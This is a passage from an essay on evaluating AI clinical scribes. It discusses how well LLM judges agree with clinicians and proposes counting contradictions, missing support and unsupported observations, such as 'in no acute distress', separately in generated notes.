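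How well a judge agrees with humans on clinical text depends on what it assesses. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a judge's ratings of clinical summaries agreed well with those of seven human raters (an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used a jury of ten models to decide whether summaries contained certain key facts. The jury's kappa with a majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians' rankings of AI outputs correlated modestly with models' rankings (0.42–0.46) and about as well with each other's (0.38–0.43).

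Checking a note's overall quality or whether it includes key facts doesn't test whether anyone made the observations it records. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which even the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. A vendor therefore can't use a good result for completeness to show that its judge recognises invented examinations.

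LLM judges may be particularly lenient when information is missing. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians and four LLM judges decided whether 50 model responses handled uncertainty appropriately. The stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52%, and all four LLM judges approved more, by 14 to 32 percentage points. The sample is small, but it shows that several LLM judges can agree with one another and still be more lenient than a clinician.

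Even perfect agreement with clinicians would not show whether "in no acute distress" is supported. Clinicians are well placed to judge whether a set of symptoms suggests an ulcer, but they have written and read this phrase thousands of times and may accept it because notes normally contain it. In the emergency departments, residents recorded many examinations that observers did not see them perform. An annotator with the same habits would probably accept the phrase, and a judge trained to agree with that annotator would learn to accept it too.

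Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24. The paper on the Augnito experiment doesn't give the number of annotators or their instructions, so its 10.4% could have been quite different with other annotators or another definition.

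However, annotators can search the transcript for a blood pressure reading without relying on clinical opinion, and they should all get the same answer. Clinicians could then judge which inferences are reasonable, while a separate check establishes whether the input contains each observation.

### Reporting three kinds of problem

A single hallucination rate combines errors that need different corrections. It would be more useful to report three:

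- **Contradiction:** the claim conflicts with something in the model's input.
- **Missing support:** the input neither states nor implies a claim about the patient's history, the doctor's reasoning or the plan.
- **Unsupported observation:** the input contains no evidence for an observation that the claim reports or implies.

A judge would first look for a contradiction, then for a statement with the same meaning, so "emesis" and "lisinopril" would pass. Next, it would check whether the claim reports an observation. If so, the input must contain that observation, however likely the finding is. The judge would accept reasonable inferences only for claims that do not report an observation, so the ulcer would also pass. In Augnito's procedure, by contrast, "in no acute distress" is also checked for reasonable inference and can pass as a standard summary.

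The sample note has three contradictions: "frequently", "nightly" and "4-8 weeks". Five claims lack support: the age, the pack-years, the blood pressure monitoring, the referral and the endoscopy. "In no acute distress" is the one unsupported observation. The precaution about penicillin passes, because the allergy and the planned test are both in the transcript. Some of these decisions are debatable; for example, another reviewer might treat "nightly" as a fair paraphrase of "most evenings".

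*The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, from Abridge, another scribe company, sorts claims into five levels: directly supported, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned and contradicted. It also rates the harm that an unsupported claim could do. It would be sensible to add that rating to the three counts, since a wrong follow-up date may matter more than an extra glass of wine. But Abridge defines a reasonable inference as one that most clinicians would confidently make from the transcript, so a very likely normal finding could qualify even if nobody had checked for it.

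The separate count matters most for phrases that a model writes every time. Suppose each of 100 notes contains 50 claims, one of which is an unsupported "in no acute distress". The phrase adds only two percentage points to the strict judge's rate and nothing to the lenient judge's. A separate count by note shows an unsupported observation in all 100 notes, and the developer knows which phrase to correct.

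The count would not show that the phrase was false in any of those notes, because many doctors will have looked at their patients without commenting. A developer should therefore let the doctor confirm or delete such a finding before reporting it as an error.

An LLM judge should be able to do much of this checking. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, eight judge designs scored notes with and without a planted error. They gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time when the error was added or altered text, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The tests did not examine plausible normal findings separately. A developer could test these with paired transcripts, as in the test proposed for scribes, by removing the doctor's spoken finding from one of them. The judge should accept "lungs clear" only for the transcript that still contains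 the finding.
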